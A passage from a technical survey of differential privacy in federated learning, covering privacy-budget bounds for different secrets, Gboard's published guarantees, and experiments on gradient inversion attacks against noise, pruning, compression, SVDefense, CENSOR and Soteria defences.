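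Suppose 5,000 smokers join a study, and the researchers publish how many have lung cancer, adding enough Laplacian noise for ε = 1. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the noise needs an average size of only 1, and the published rate is typically off by 0.02 percentage points. An insurer who knows that Anna smokes can now estimate her risk much better, and could have done so even if she had refused to take part. This does not breach DP, because Anna's record made almost no difference to the published result.

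Other people's records can also contain facts about a person. If Anna's brother types her address on his phone, the address stays in the training data even if everything from Anna's phone is removed. Kazan and colleagues list three ways to separate such knowledge from what a person's own record reveals. The first is to assume an informed adversary, who already knows what the brother typed. The second is to assume that people's records are independent, which may be unreasonable for a contagious disease. The third is to compare what the attacker believes after the release with what they would have believed after a release without Anna's data.

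Experimenters can mistake knowledge about a population for leakage. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, ran fourteen attacks on tables made from real records by thirteen synthesis or de-identification methods. The attacker knew a few of a person's attributes, such as age and sex, and guessed the others. Golob and colleagues ran each attack on people in the original data and on people from the same population who were not in it. Only the gap between the two success rates is evidence that a table exposes individual records. Most of the successful guesses reflected patterns in the population. Gradient inversion experiments need a similar check, because an attack with a good image generator can produce a plausible face from the label alone.

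Attacks on the six methods that satisfied DP improved as ε rose to about 10, then stopped improving because these methods were too simple to reproduce finer detail. This plateau therefore does not show that an ε of 1,000 would be safe for a neural network, which can memorise much more.

### Secrets with few possible values

A budget that protects a whole photograph may not protect a single fact about it, because κ, the attacker's chance of success without the release, is much higher for the fact. If an attacker considers a yes-or-no fact true with probability p, pure DP limits the probability they can assign to it after the release to

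p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−ε)).

Kazan and colleagues apply this to a manager who receives a noisy count of the employees who feel unsupported. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee complained, an ε of 0.1 keeps the estimate between 48% and 52%. At ε = 10 there is practically no limit, just as for membership inference.

The running example, a gradient clipped to norm 1 and released with noise of variance 0.01, shows the same contrast for images. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a portrait except whether the person wears glasses. They can compute the clipped gradient for both versions and pick the one closer to the release. If the two gradients are a distance L apart, the attacker is right with probability Φ(L/0.2). That probability is 84% at a distance of 0.2, a tenth of the largest possible, and 98% at 0.4. But with the same noise, an attacker trying to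 reconstruct a target with 3,072 independent Gaussian values still has at least 97% of the squared error they would have without the release.

In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025), Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues calculated how small ε must be for different kinds of secrets. They measure the attacker's advantage, which is the increase in the chance of guessing correctly as a share of the largest possible increase. Under pure DP, the formula above applies to any guess, even when some values of the secret are more common than others, if p is the chance that the guess is right without the release. By this formula, the advantage stays below 5% as long as ε is at most ln(1 + 0.0526/p).

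| Secret | Chance of guessing it without the release | Largest ε for an advantage of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fact, both answers equally likely | 50% | 0.10 |
| Most popular nine-digit password | about 18% | 0.25 |
| One of ten equally likely values | 10% | 0.42 |
| Most predictable name in a set of emails | about 0.5% | 2.4 |
| Random four-digit number | 0.01% | 6.3 |
| Random nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 17.8 |

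The rows for passwords and names use values of ε at δ = 0.00001 from Swanberg and colleagues, who assumed that a few passwords are very common and used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how easily someone could guess a name from the surrounding text. The chances shown come from applying the formula to these values. The most popular nine-digit password needs an ε about 70 times smaller than a random number of the same length. Failing to extract random numbers planted in the training data is therefore weak evidence that real passwords are safe.

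*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a separate privacy budget for each attribute. If each of ten attributes has a budget of at most ε₀ = 1, the guarantee for the whole record is ε = 10, but the smaller budget still applies to an attacker who wants only one attribute. This suits tables better than photographs. Whether someone wears glasses affects hundreds of pixels, so a small budget per pixel adds up to a large one for the glasses.

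### How much data one guarantee covers

DP-SGD usually protects one training example. If a participant holds m photographs of the same car, the number plate has less protection than any single photograph. In the worst case, their gradients all point the same way, so removing all m photographs moves the gradient sum by mC instead of C, where C is the clipping norm. The privacy budget for the group is m·ε under pure DP and m²·ρ under zCDP, because ρ grows with the square of the distance the sum moves.

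Training with √T/σ = 1, or ρ = 0.5, limits an attacker's chance of reading a plate that appears in one photograph to 0.33%. If the plate appears in two photographs, the limit rises to 4.3%. With three it is 24%, and with five 90%. With twenty, ρ is 200 and the guarantee is vacuous. The real leakage may be smaller, since gradients of different photographs rarely align perfectly, but the bound must hold even when they do.

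Client-level differential privacy protects everything a participant contributes. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes the Gboard system, in which each phone trains on its own data and clips the total change to the model to a fixed maximum length. The server then adds noise scaled to that length. A participant with a thousand photographs therefore has the same maximum influence as a participant with one, and the guarantee compares training with and without all the data on a phone.

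The guarantee covers a device, not a person. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has a guarantee of 4ρ rather than ρ if both devices take part. Kazan and colleagues mention that some organisations protect each user's data one day at a time. Under that approach, a secret that the user repeats every day for a month has a privacy budget of about 30ε.

Client-level DP works best with many clients. With a noise multiplier of 5, averaging 6,500 clipped updates leaves noise of less than 0.001C in each entry, while averaging ten leaves 0.5C. Ten hospitals would therefore need to protect individual patients instead of whole hospitals. Each hospital could combine all of a patient's scans into one gradient before clipping, so that the guarantee covers the patient rather than a single scan.

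### Protection from the server

In central DP, the server receives the updates without noise, sums them and then adds noise. As with the earlier Gboard models, the guarantee holds against anyone who sees the resulting models, but not against the server.

In local DP, each participant adds enough noise to protect their update on its own. Participants don't have to trust the server, provided that their own software actually clips the update and adds the noise. The model is less accurate than under central DP because the total noise is larger. If 6,500 phones each add noise of standard deviation σC, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σC·√6,500, about 81 times what central DP needs for the same privacy budget.

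Secure aggregation hides the individual updates instead. Suppose two phones want to send the numbers 3 and 5. They agree on a secret random number, say 40, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 43 and −35 and adds them to get 8, but cannot determine what either phone contributed. A real protocol does this for every entry of the update and for many phones, and must also handle phones that disconnect.

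Showing the server only the exact sum of the updates does not by itself give a DP guarantee, because the sum still depends on every update. A server that knows all the updates but one can subtract them from the sum to recover the last. A dishonest server could do this by filling a round with fake phones that it controls and including only one real phone.

Distributed DP combines secure aggregation with noise. Each of n participants adds a small share of noise, with standard deviation σC/√n, so the sum contains the same noise as in central DP. With 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 5, one round has ρ = 1/(2 × 5²) = 0.02 against a server that sees only the sum. Against a server that could read a single update, ρ would be 6,500 times as large, or 130, which is a weaker guarantee than the running example's ρ = 50.

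The guarantee also depends on how many participants are honest, because fake phones would add no noise. If half of the 6,500 are fake, ρ doubles to 0.04. It rises to 2 if only 65 are real, and to 130 if only one is. Distributed DP therefore requires some way to stop the server from inventing participants. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, also cites the fragility and overhead of the cryptography as reasons to use secure hardware.

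Google's newest system uses that approach. Daly and colleagues explain that each phone checks the public log of permitted programs before it uploads anything. Outsiders can also read the log to see how the programs apply DP. In the older system, phone owners could not verify what the server did. The hardware also controls restarts after a crash. An operator who could rerun the same round with new noise could average the results and remove some of the noise, so the hardware lets a program resume only from a point after the last published result.

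The guarantee now depends on trusting the hardware and the published code. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found several side channels (indirect leaks, such as the time a computation takes) in Google's platform that a hypothetical insider could use to get around the DP guarantee. They showed how to close two of them with DP, and Google has implemented one of these fixes. A complete failure of the hardware would be worse than in the older design, because an attacker would get the training data directly, without having to invert a gradient.

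### What Gboard's published budgets imply

Gboard is the best-documented deployment. In February 2022, Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* announced a Spanish next-word prediction model with ρ = 0.81. As far as Google Research knew, it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal DP guarantee. Xu and Zhang's *Synthetic and federated* (2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard production language model trained on user data had such a guarantee.

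The smallest privacy budgets depend on very large populations. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports ε = 0.994 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a Portuguese model in Brazil. More than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone could take part more than twice. The new secure hardware also reduces how often each phone takes part, because the program has all the data before training starts and can schedule it evenly. Daly and colleagues cut the maximum from eight rounds per phone to three over 5,000 rounds of training an English model.

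These systems add Gaussian noise that is correlated between rounds, so later noise partly cancels earlier noise. The Gaussian formula for reconstruction still applies, with √(2ρ) in place of √T/σ. The table gives the resulting limits for an attacker who has all the released models and knows everything except one secret on one phone, assuming all values of the secret are equally likely.

| Gboard model | ρ | Yes-or-no fact | Four-digit code | Nine-digit number |
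|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest budget in the 2024 list | 1.86 | 97% | 3.7% | 1 in 42,000 |
| First Spanish model, 2022 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.72% | 1 in 870,000 |
| Earlier English production model | 0.641 | 87% | 0.48% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| English model on secure hardware, 2026 | 0.215 | 74% | 0.11% | 1 in 22 million |
| Smallest budget in the 2024 list | 0.0144 | 57% | 0.02% | 1 in 360 million |

These guarantees are strong for long or unpredictable secrets. At ρ = 0.215, the models can reveal at most 0.31 bits about everything on a phone, beyond what the attacker could learn from the other phones. An attacker could not reconstruct a private message of any length from that unless they could nearly guess it already. A yes-or-no fact has much less protection, although the limits in the table are worst cases that a real attack may not approach.

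Each budget covers one model. If the same phone contributed to both English models in the table, its total ρ would be 0.856. The limits also assume that the attacker never sees the phone's own update. In 2024, Xu and Zhang named only two models that also used secure aggregation, and in 2025 they described central DP with a trusted server. Daly and colleagues say that Google deployed secure aggregation and distributed DP in the older system because the server was untrusted, but the published budgets for the older models are for central DP, which does not protect against an untrusted server.

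### Judging a claim of differential privacy

Claims about DP are hard to compare when they leave out the protected unit or where the noise is added. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST as Special Publication 800-226, is meant to help organisations assess privacy promises, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid and describe "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice.

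The vendor's promise is stronger than DP can support, since any useful budget leaves the attacker some chance of success. Even an exact figure can mislead. Gboard's first Spanish model had an ε of 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for all the data on a phone. If another company reported the same ε for single messages, someone whose address appeared in 100 messages would have a guarantee of about ρ = 8,100, which offers no meaningful protection. A participant worried about gradient inversion also needs to know whether anyone can read the update before noise is added, and how many models will use the same data.

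### The case for a weaker attacker

Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) make the opposite complaint in *Attaxonomy*. They argue that the attacker DP assumes, who knows every record but one, is often far too strong to be a useful guide for choosing ε. The earlier experiment with handwritten digits supports them, because the candidate-list attack did no better than chance when the attacker did not know the other 128 training examples.

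A large ε can also come from loose accounting. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) analysed one classifier, with the same noise, in several ways. Simple composition gave an ε of 8,421, while Rényi DP gave 10. Tighter accounting lowers the proved bound without assuming a weaker attacker. Assuming that the attacker lacks certain knowledge can also reduce the bound, but the result then holds only for attackers who lack that knowledge.

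Cummings and colleagues group the assumptions under three roles. The crafter determines where the data come from, what unit DP protects and how the target is chosen. The attacker has a goal, some access to the computation, and some knowledge of the population and the dataset. The evaluator decides what counts as success and what to compare it with. Among attackers, a curious federated server sees every intermediate gradient but may know none of the other records, while someone who downloads the finished model sees much less of the computation.

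Cummings and colleagues applied the taxonomy to a synthetic dataset that Israel's Ministry of Health released in 2024, which was based on about 166,000 births and had ε = 9.98. The dataset's designers had limited ε to 10 partly because earlier releases elsewhere had used similar values. Cummings and colleagues considered three possible attackers, each of whom poses a different risk at the same ε: a health organisation that already holds many of the records, a chain of baby shops that can infer some details from purchases, and a curious neighbour who knows none of the records.

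Some reconstruction bounds assume that the attacker knows only the population. Under pure DP, such an attacker's chance of reconstructing a randomly chosen record is at most κ·e^ε, the same bound as for an informed adversary. The chance of reconstructing at least one of n records is at most n·κ·e^ε. With 166,000 records and κ equal to one in a billion, this second bound is 0.05% at ε = 1, but at ε = 9.98 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A less informed attacker may well do worse in practice, but these theorems do not prove it.

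Swanberg and colleagues' framework covers attacks on many people at once. Suppose 100 people each contribute one random four-digit number under pure DP with ε = 8. The formula limits the attacker's chance of guessing each number to 23%. If the numbers are independent, the attacker does no better overall than if each guess had an independent 23% chance of being correct. The attacker can therefore expect at most 23 correct guesses, and has less than a 1% chance of getting more than 35. With approximate DP, the bound on the chance of getting more than 35 includes an extra term of about nδ for n targets.

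The bounds were compared with attacks on GPT-2 models fine-tuned with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets, each with ten possible values. For equally likely values, the bound almost matched the best possible attack on an idealised Gaussian release. For passwords and names, the best attack fell short of the bound, so a tighter bound may be possible. The attack on the real models did clearly worse at ε = 10, probably in part because the attacker saw only the final weights.

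### When the assumptions about the attacker fail

A guarantee based on typical data may be worthless if the attacker can influence the other records. Cummings and colleagues describe a procedure that publishes one record if all the others consist entirely of zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. Random data almost never meet this condition, so an attacker who knows only the population gains practically nothing, but one who can insert records of zeros gets the target's record every time. A dishonest server can do something similar by filling a training round with fake participants. The procedure does not satisfy DP, which would have limited the damage whatever the other records were.

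A wrong estimate of what the attacker can guess is just as serious. Suppose an organisation assumes that nine-digit secrets are random and chooses ε = 17.8, which would limit the attacker's advantage to 5%. If the secrets are passwords, the DP guarantee still holds, but the same formula allows an advantage of more than 99.9999% for the most popular one.

The assumption of independence fails when people share a secret. At ε = 1, the limit on the chance of reconstructing a four-digit code from one person's record is about 0.03%. If ten colleagues all contribute the same door code, the relevant budget is ε = 10 and the limit rises to 69%. Swanberg and colleagues warn that their bounds could create false confidence and should not be used as a general excuse for weaker protection.

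## Experiments on noise, pruning and compression with stronger attackers

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found that their attack stopped producing recognisable images once a participant set more than 70% of the gradient's entries to zero. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, warned that better attacks might overcome this level of pruning. A year later, Yue and colleagues recovered images from gradients with 95% of the entries removed.

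The result of such an experiment depends as much on the attack as on the defence. Measuring the defence alone would require testing it against the best possible attack, which Balunović and colleagues derived.

### The best attack on a given defence

They describe a defence by a distribution p(g|x), the probability of sending the gradient g when the private image is x. The attacker knows this distribution, and therefore how the defence works, but not the random numbers it drew. An attack f succeeds if its guess f(g) lies within a distance r of the true image, so its success probability is

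E_g [ ∫ p(x|g) dx over all images x within r of f(g) ].

Given a gradient g, the best attacker picks the guess with the most posterior probability p(x|g) within distance r of it. By Bayes' rule, p(x|g) is proportional to p(g|x)·p(x), so as r shrinks, the best guess becomes the image x with the highest log p(g|x) + log p(x). Gradient matching with an image prior is based on this rule.

Reconstruction robustness limits the same success probability, with r in place of η. A theorem of this kind therefore gives an upper bound on the best attacker's success probability, while an experiment with any weaker attacker gives only a lower bound on it.

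Older attacks follow the same rule with specific assumptions about the two distributions. Zhu and colleagues' squared distance is correct for Gaussian noise and treats all images as equally likely. Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack assumes that only the gradient's direction matters and uses total variation as its prior. A defence that changes the gradient in some other way violates these assumptions and may defeat the attack for that reason alone.

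Suppose a defence sets a random half of the entries to zero and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The correct distribution for one entry is a mixture,

p(g_i|x) = ½·N(g_i; 0, s²) + ½·N(g_i; g_i(x), s²),

where g_i(x) is the entry that image x would produce and N is the Gaussian density. Let s be 0.1, and suppose that the true image produces an entry of 1, which the defence happens to prune. The server receives a value near 0. The squared-distance attack counts this as a penalty of 1²/(2 × 0.1²) = 50 against the true image. Under the correct distribution the penalty is only ln 2, or 0.7, because half of all entries end up near 0 whatever the image was.

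Balunović and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network, attacking one image at a time. The noise had a standard deviation (or, for Laplacian noise, a scale) of 0.1, and they tuned every attack over about 500 combinations of settings. The table gives the average PSNR, in decibels, of the reconstructions of 100 CIFAR-10 images attacked before training began.

| Defence | Squared distance | Absolute difference | Cosine | Matched to the defence |
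|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.81 | 21.49 | 21.53 | 21.86 |
| Laplacian noise | 21.02 | 21.89 | 20.87 | 21.87 |
| Pruning and Gaussian noise | 16.60 | 16.20 | 18.73 | 20.73 |
| Pruning and Laplacian noise | 16.25 | 16.13 | 17.40 | 20.54 |

Pruning added 5.2 dB of protection to Gaussian noise against the squared-distance attack but only 1.1 dB against the matched attack, so most of the apparent benefit came from using a mismatched attack.

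The results also show how much such scores depend on tuning. For Gaussian noise, the matched attack is the same as the squared-distance attack up to a constant, and for Laplacian noise it is the same as the absolute-difference attack up to a constant. After 500 training steps, however, the matched attack was 0.7 dB behind its equivalent in both cases. A difference of less than a decibel between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

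Even the matched attack was an approximation, because nobody knows the true p(x) for photographs. In a further test on MNIST, adding a simple penalty for pixel values outside 0 to 1 improved the squared-distance attack against all four defences, by 0.1 to 0.5 dB. The noise had the same variance as in the running example, but it gave no finite ε because the gradients were not clipped.

### Hidden help for the attacker

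Experiments can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues found that the published code for the cosine attack gave the attacker the private images' labels and batch-normalisation statistics, neither of which a participant needs to send. The network uses the batch-normalisation statistics to rescale its internal signals, so an attacker who lacks them computes the wrong gradient even for the right image.

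They withheld the statistics and tried two replacements. The first used the averages over the whole training set and gave poor reconstructions. The second worked better. It computed the statistics from the candidate images during the search and kept them close to those averages. This recovered much of a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, though with less detail. It failed to produce a recognisable version of a single high-resolution ImageNet picture.

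Withholding the labels also made the reconstructions worse. An attacker can infer from the gradient which classes are present in a batch, but not how many images belong to each. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so any batch of more than ten images must contain repeated labels.

Huang and colleagues concluded that participants could defend themselves against the best attacks of 2021 with little loss of accuracy, particularly by combining defences. Testing an attack without giving it the batch-normalisation statistics is more realistic, but the result still applies only to that attack. In some systems, attackers do have these statistics because participants upload them along with their gradients. In others, attackers don't need them, since a shallow network may have no batch normalisation.

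### Images from compressed gradients

Yue and colleagues improved the attack. They removed batch normalisation from the networks, so their attacker did not need its statistics, but they assumed the attacker knew the labels. Each participant trained for five local epochs on 16 ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels and sent only the total change to the model, as in FedAvg.

The attack reduces the number of unknowns by searching over a smaller image. A colour picture of this size has 49,152 values, while a version a quarter as wide and a quarter as high has 3,072. The attack enlarges the smaller image each time it computes the dummy gradient. The result is blurred, so a second network, trained to repair shrunken, blurred and noisy ImageNet pictures, then restores the detail.

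Neither part worked well alone, but together they lowered the LPIPS distance from about 0.7 to 0.2 and cut search steps from about 10,000 to 100. The cosine attack recovered nothing meaningful from the same updates, even without a defence.

The attack then recovered recognisable images from three kinds of compressed update: two that rounded each entry to 3 bits and one that kept only the largest 5% of entries. For updates reduced to their signs, Yue and colleagues changed the mismatch to

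‖tanh(g(x′)) − sign(g)‖².

The tanh function is a smooth approximation of the sign function, so the attacker compresses the dummy gradient in nearly the same way as the real one. The reconstructions had poor contrast because signs carry no magnitudes, but they showed the main objects and the layout of the background.

Compression removes most of the bits in an update but can leave more than enough to describe the images, which helps to explain this result. The attacker must solve for 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 unknowns, while a network with a million parameters sends a million signs.

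The attack has limits. In a batch of 128, the best 16 reconstructions were informative, but the worst 16 were almost unrecognisable. The repair network was also trained on ImageNet, the dataset the private images came from.

In a variant, the attacker searched an image generator's outputs for a realistic picture resembling the first reconstruction. On four examples, the average PSNR fell from about 21 to 15 dB, but the pictures became more informative. When an image-tagging network labelled the original and the reconstruction, they shared 58–63% of their combined tags, compared with 25–43% before. The reconstructions shared only about 25% with other pictures of the same class, so the attack had recovered more than the label. The attack failed on complicated scenes and did not reveal whose faces were shown.

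### A claim that differential privacy fails

Yue and colleagues report that DP noise does not stop their attack either. They clipped each example's gradient to a norm of 4 in every layer and added Gaussian noise. When the noise was as strong as the gradient (0 dB), most of the pictures' structure remained visible. Some structure was still visible at −20 dB, where the noise was much stronger than the gradient and severely reduced the model's accuracy.

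The reported ε values for signal-to-noise ratios of −20, −15, −10, −5 and 0 dB are 108.0, 15.2, 4.6, 1.9 and 1.0, respectively. This pairs the most noise with the largest ε, which cannot be right for a fixed clipping norm, so the ε values are presumably in reverse order. The appendices give neither a derivation of ε nor a value for δ.

Reversing the list does not make the figures fit. By the conversion for signal-to-noise ratios, a network with k parameters has ρ of at least k·10^(S/10)/2 at S decibels. Averaging 16 images reduces the influence of each one, which can lower this by a factor of at most 16², so

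ρ ≥ k·10^(S/10)/512.

An ε of 1.0 at δ = 0.00001 requires a ρ of at most 0.036. At −20 dB, only a network with fewer than 2,000 parameters could meet this limit, and practical image networks are far larger. With 10 million parameters, ρ is at least 195 at −20 dB and 19,500 at 0 dB. The reported values may rely on the random selection of participants, which does not protect an update from the server that receives it.

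If ε had really been 1.0, each update could have revealed at most 0.05 bits about any one picture, which is far too little to show its structure. The experiment still shows that a picture can remain visible when the noise is as strong as the gradient. Bouros and Liavas later found the same at 0 dB, where the formal guarantee was extremely weak. Neither result is evidence that DP fails at a small ε.

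### Diffusion models as image priors

Squared distance is already the matched score for Gaussian noise, so an attacker can improve only by searching better or using a better prior. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as the prior. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures and generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps.

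At each of these steps, the attack uses the observed gradient to make the picture resemble the private one, while the diffusion model keeps it looking like a picture. The model first predicts the clean picture behind the current noisy one. The attacker computes the gradient that this prediction would produce and finds the change to the picture that would most quickly reduce the distance between this gradient and the observed one. The next step combines this change, weighted at 20%, with the random change the model would ordinarily make.

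Meng and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on other faces to try to reconstruct single CelebA face photographs of 256 × 256 pixels from the gradients of a small convolutional network. They added Gaussian noise to the gradients without clipping them, so no finite ε applies. The last column of the table gives the ε that one release would have if the participant had clipped every gradient to length 1.

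| Noise variance | PSNR | ε with clipping to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 dB | none |
| 0.0001 | 28.0 dB | 5,480 |
| 0.001 | 24.1 dB | 652 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 dB | 98 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 dB | 20 |

Clipping would shorten the longer gradients without weakening the noise, so the attack would probably do no better against clipped gradients. If so, the attack works well only at privacy budgets in the hundreds or thousands. At a noise variance of 0.1, the mean squared error was 0.125, which corresponds to a PSNR of 9.0 dB. This is a poor reconstruction, since even a plain mid-grey picture never has an error above 0.25.

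The scores for noisy gradients also favour the attacker. During each run, the reconstructed image first approached the original, then moved away from it as the attack began to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the peak PSNR, which they found by comparing the image at each step with the original. A real attacker does not have the original and would have to guess when to stop.

At a noise variance of 0.01, the results varied widely between attacks. The original squared-distance attack reached 6.6 dB, the cosine attack 11.3 dB, the best rival, which used an older kind of image generator, 13.9 dB, and the diffusion attack 15.0 dB. The 1.1 dB gap between the last two is not much larger than the differences that tuning alone produced in the experiments of Balunović and colleagues. The gap of more than 8 dB between the squared-distance and diffusion attacks is much harder to explain that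 way, and a participant who had chosen the noise level by testing only the squared-distance attack would have badly overestimated the protection.

Laplacian noise of the same variance gave results within half a decibel of these. Batch size and model architecture mattered as much as the noise. Without noise, the PSNR fell from 41.1 dB for a single image to 24.5 dB for a batch of two and 12.1 dB for a batch of eight. Against ResNet-18, the attack reached only 10.8 dB on a single image, even without noise.

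Meng and colleagues propose predicting such differences with a score based on the size of J, the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the pixels, which also determines the Fisher-information bound. The score correctly ranked ResNet-18 as the hardest target but was less reliable among the others. For example, a five-layer fully connected network scored less than half as high as the convolutional network, yet it gave better reconstructions, at 45.1 dB. Meng and colleagues also prove error bounds, but these apply to an approximation inside their own attack and do not limit what another attacker could recover.

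Without noise, the attack also reconstructed photographs of other subjects, at 26 to 27 dB, although the diffusion model was trained only on faces. The noise experiments used only faces, for which the prior worked best.

### Small changes that defeat a defence

*SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) measured how much the protection from five defences depends on the attacker not accounting for them. It ran the ordinary cosine attack on MNIST digits, then a version adapted to each defence.

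| Defence | How the attacker adapts | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest 90% of entries | Prunes the dummy gradient in the same places | 12.9 dB | 36.1 dB |
| Pruning the smallest 75% and the largest 5% | Same | 9.7 dB | 35.6 dB |
| Soteria | Same | 10.8 dB | 38.7 dB |
| PRECODE | Searches for the defence's random numbers along with the image | 3.6 dB | 57.4 dB |
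| CENSOR | Waits until the defence switches off | 8.2 dB | 16.4 dB |

With the first two defences, the attacker can identify the missing entries because they appear as zeros in the update. Soteria and PRECODE both disturb the network's internal representation of the image. Two further defences failed in a similar way. One rounds the gradient and hides its range, and the other varies the learning rate at random. The attacker can treat the hidden range or learning rate as one more unknown in the search, which raised the PSNR from 4.3 to 45.7 dB for the rounding defence and from 12.9 to 31.2 dB for the random learning rate.

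Luo and colleagues left noise out of this comparison because the usual adaptation, averaging over simulated copies of the noise, makes the attack worse. This happens because, under the Bayes-optimal rule, an attacker who knows that the noise is Gaussian should compare the update with the noiseless dummy gradient, as the squared-distance attack already does. This does not show that noise is safe against an attacker with a better prior.

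### Sending an update at right angles to the gradient

The result for CENSOR, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, is weak evidence about its central idea, because the adaptive attack used later, unprotected rounds. In the protected rounds, CENSOR sends an update at right angles to the true gradient. An ordinary gradient-matching attack then searches for an image whose gradient points in the direction of that update instead of the true gradient.

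An attacker with a list of candidate images can check which one's gradient is at right angles to the update. Zhang and colleagues argue that the leakage is negligible because a model with m parameters leaves m − k dimensions to choose from when the batch has k examples, but the number of free dimensions does not prevent this check.

An attacker without a list gets two exact facts per layer, the right angle and the original length. A model with 20 layers therefore gives 40 equations per round, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 unknowns. If a participant used the same single image in every round, the equations would outnumber the unknowns after 77 rounds. The equations are nonlinear and may be hard to solve, but comparing their number with the number of unknowns does not rule out a solution.

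Keeping CENSOR active throughout training would remove the unprotected rounds, but when Luo and colleagues tried this, final accuracy fell by 8% to 18% on four tasks.

### Keeping only the strongest patterns in the gradient

Luo and colleagues designed SVDefense to change every entry of the gradient in a way that the attacker cannot undo. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, with a singular value that gives its strength. The defence keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest.

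The number it keeps depends on the squared singular values. The participant divides each by their total to get shares that sum to 1, and computes the entropy e of the shares. The defence then keeps the fewest patterns whose combined share exceeds

T = 1 − exp(−βe),

with β = 0.3 by default. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the shares are 82%, 9% and 9%, the entropy is 0.60 and T is 16%, so the defence keeps only the first pattern. Luo and colleagues chose this rule because participants whose data come mostly from a few classes were easier to attack and had lower entropies, so they lose more of their gradient. Before the decomposition, the defence also gives more weight to output channels with larger gradients, to preserve accuracy.

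The rule gives no protection in the simplest case of gradient inversion. For a single image, every row of a fully connected layer's weight gradient is a multiple of the layer's input. The matrix therefore contains only one pattern, with one nonzero singular value and an entropy of zero. This makes T zero, so the defence keeps that pattern and the gradient leaves the device unchanged. If this is the network's first layer, the attacker can recover the image from the gradient. The tests did not reveal this failure because none of the networks began with a fully connected layer.

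SVDefense is also a fixed function of the data, so an attacker with a list of candidates can apply it to each one and compare the results. It even sends the exact length of the gradient in each output channel.

Luo and colleagues prove a theorem about SVDefense that uses the symbols ε and δ, but with different meanings from those in DP. The theorem assumes an attack whose gradient error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and shows that SVDefense raises this upper bound. A higher upper bound does not show that the error itself is higher. A guarantee for the participant would need a lower bound on the error of every attack.

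The experimental results for SVDefense are better than its theory. On CIFAR-10, the cosine attack reached 23.9 dB without a defence, 12.8 dB with Gaussian noise of scale 0.03 and 12.5 dB with SVDefense. In a test on spoken keywords, the same noise reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 53.5%, while accuracy with SVDefense was 79.9%. Luo and colleagues label the noise as DP but give no ε and describe no clipping for it, so these results do not show how well-tuned DP-SGD would have performed.

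They trained a network to turn protected gradients back into images, using data similar to the participant's. This raised the PSNR against SVDefense to 14.3 dB. Against Gaussian noise it reached 15.9 dB, even though the noise was more than three times as strong as before. They did not test SVDefense against the adaptation that had defeated pruning, which would apply SVDefense's truncation to the dummy gradient.

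Luo and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic, since someone who already has similar data would have little reason to steal more. That is doubtful for personal photographs, because an attacker may have thousands of public portraits and still want the one on a particular phone.

### Adding noise to the image first

The shadow defence of Jiang and colleagues adds noise to the training images and doesn't change the gradient calculation. In each round, the participant computes a trial update and uses a generator that imitates the attacker to try to reconstruct the images from it. The participant then adds noise where the reconstruction shows it is needed, trains on the noisy images and sends the resulting update.

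This defence lowered the attacker's PSNR by 3.73 dB on chest X-rays and 2.78 dB on retinal photographs, compared with no defence. The mean squared error of the reconstructions rose by factors of roughly 2.4 and 1.9, respectively. The F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, was less than 1% below that of the leading alternative defences.

These gains are modest for a defence whose effectiveness depends on the attack. Balunović and colleagues improved reconstructions from pruned CIFAR-10 gradients by 4.1 dB just by replacing the squared distance with the matched score. Even a perfect inversion of the update would return only the noisy image, but the defence adds less noise to the regions that matter for the diagnosis, so those regions would be the clearest. An attacker could also run the published defence on public scans to produce pairs of noisy and clean images, then train a network on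 them to remove the noise, as Yue and colleagues did for blurred reconstructions.

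## Experiments on defences built into the model, its inputs or the training setup

Noise, pruning and compression alter a gradient after the participant has computed it. A participant can instead change the network, the images or the batch so that the gradient is harder to invert. These changes often reduce accuracy only slightly, and some, such as dropout, are already part of ordinary training. Most stopped the first attacks tried on them, but attackers later defeated many of them by using a different part of the update or by attacking earlier in training.

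### Soteria

Soteria protects one fully connected layer, whose input is a list of numbers r that represents the image. The participant looks for a list r′ that differs from r in only a few entries but would lead an attacker to reconstruct an image as far as possible from the original. The participant then computes this layer's gradient from r′ and sends it with the true gradients of all the other layers.

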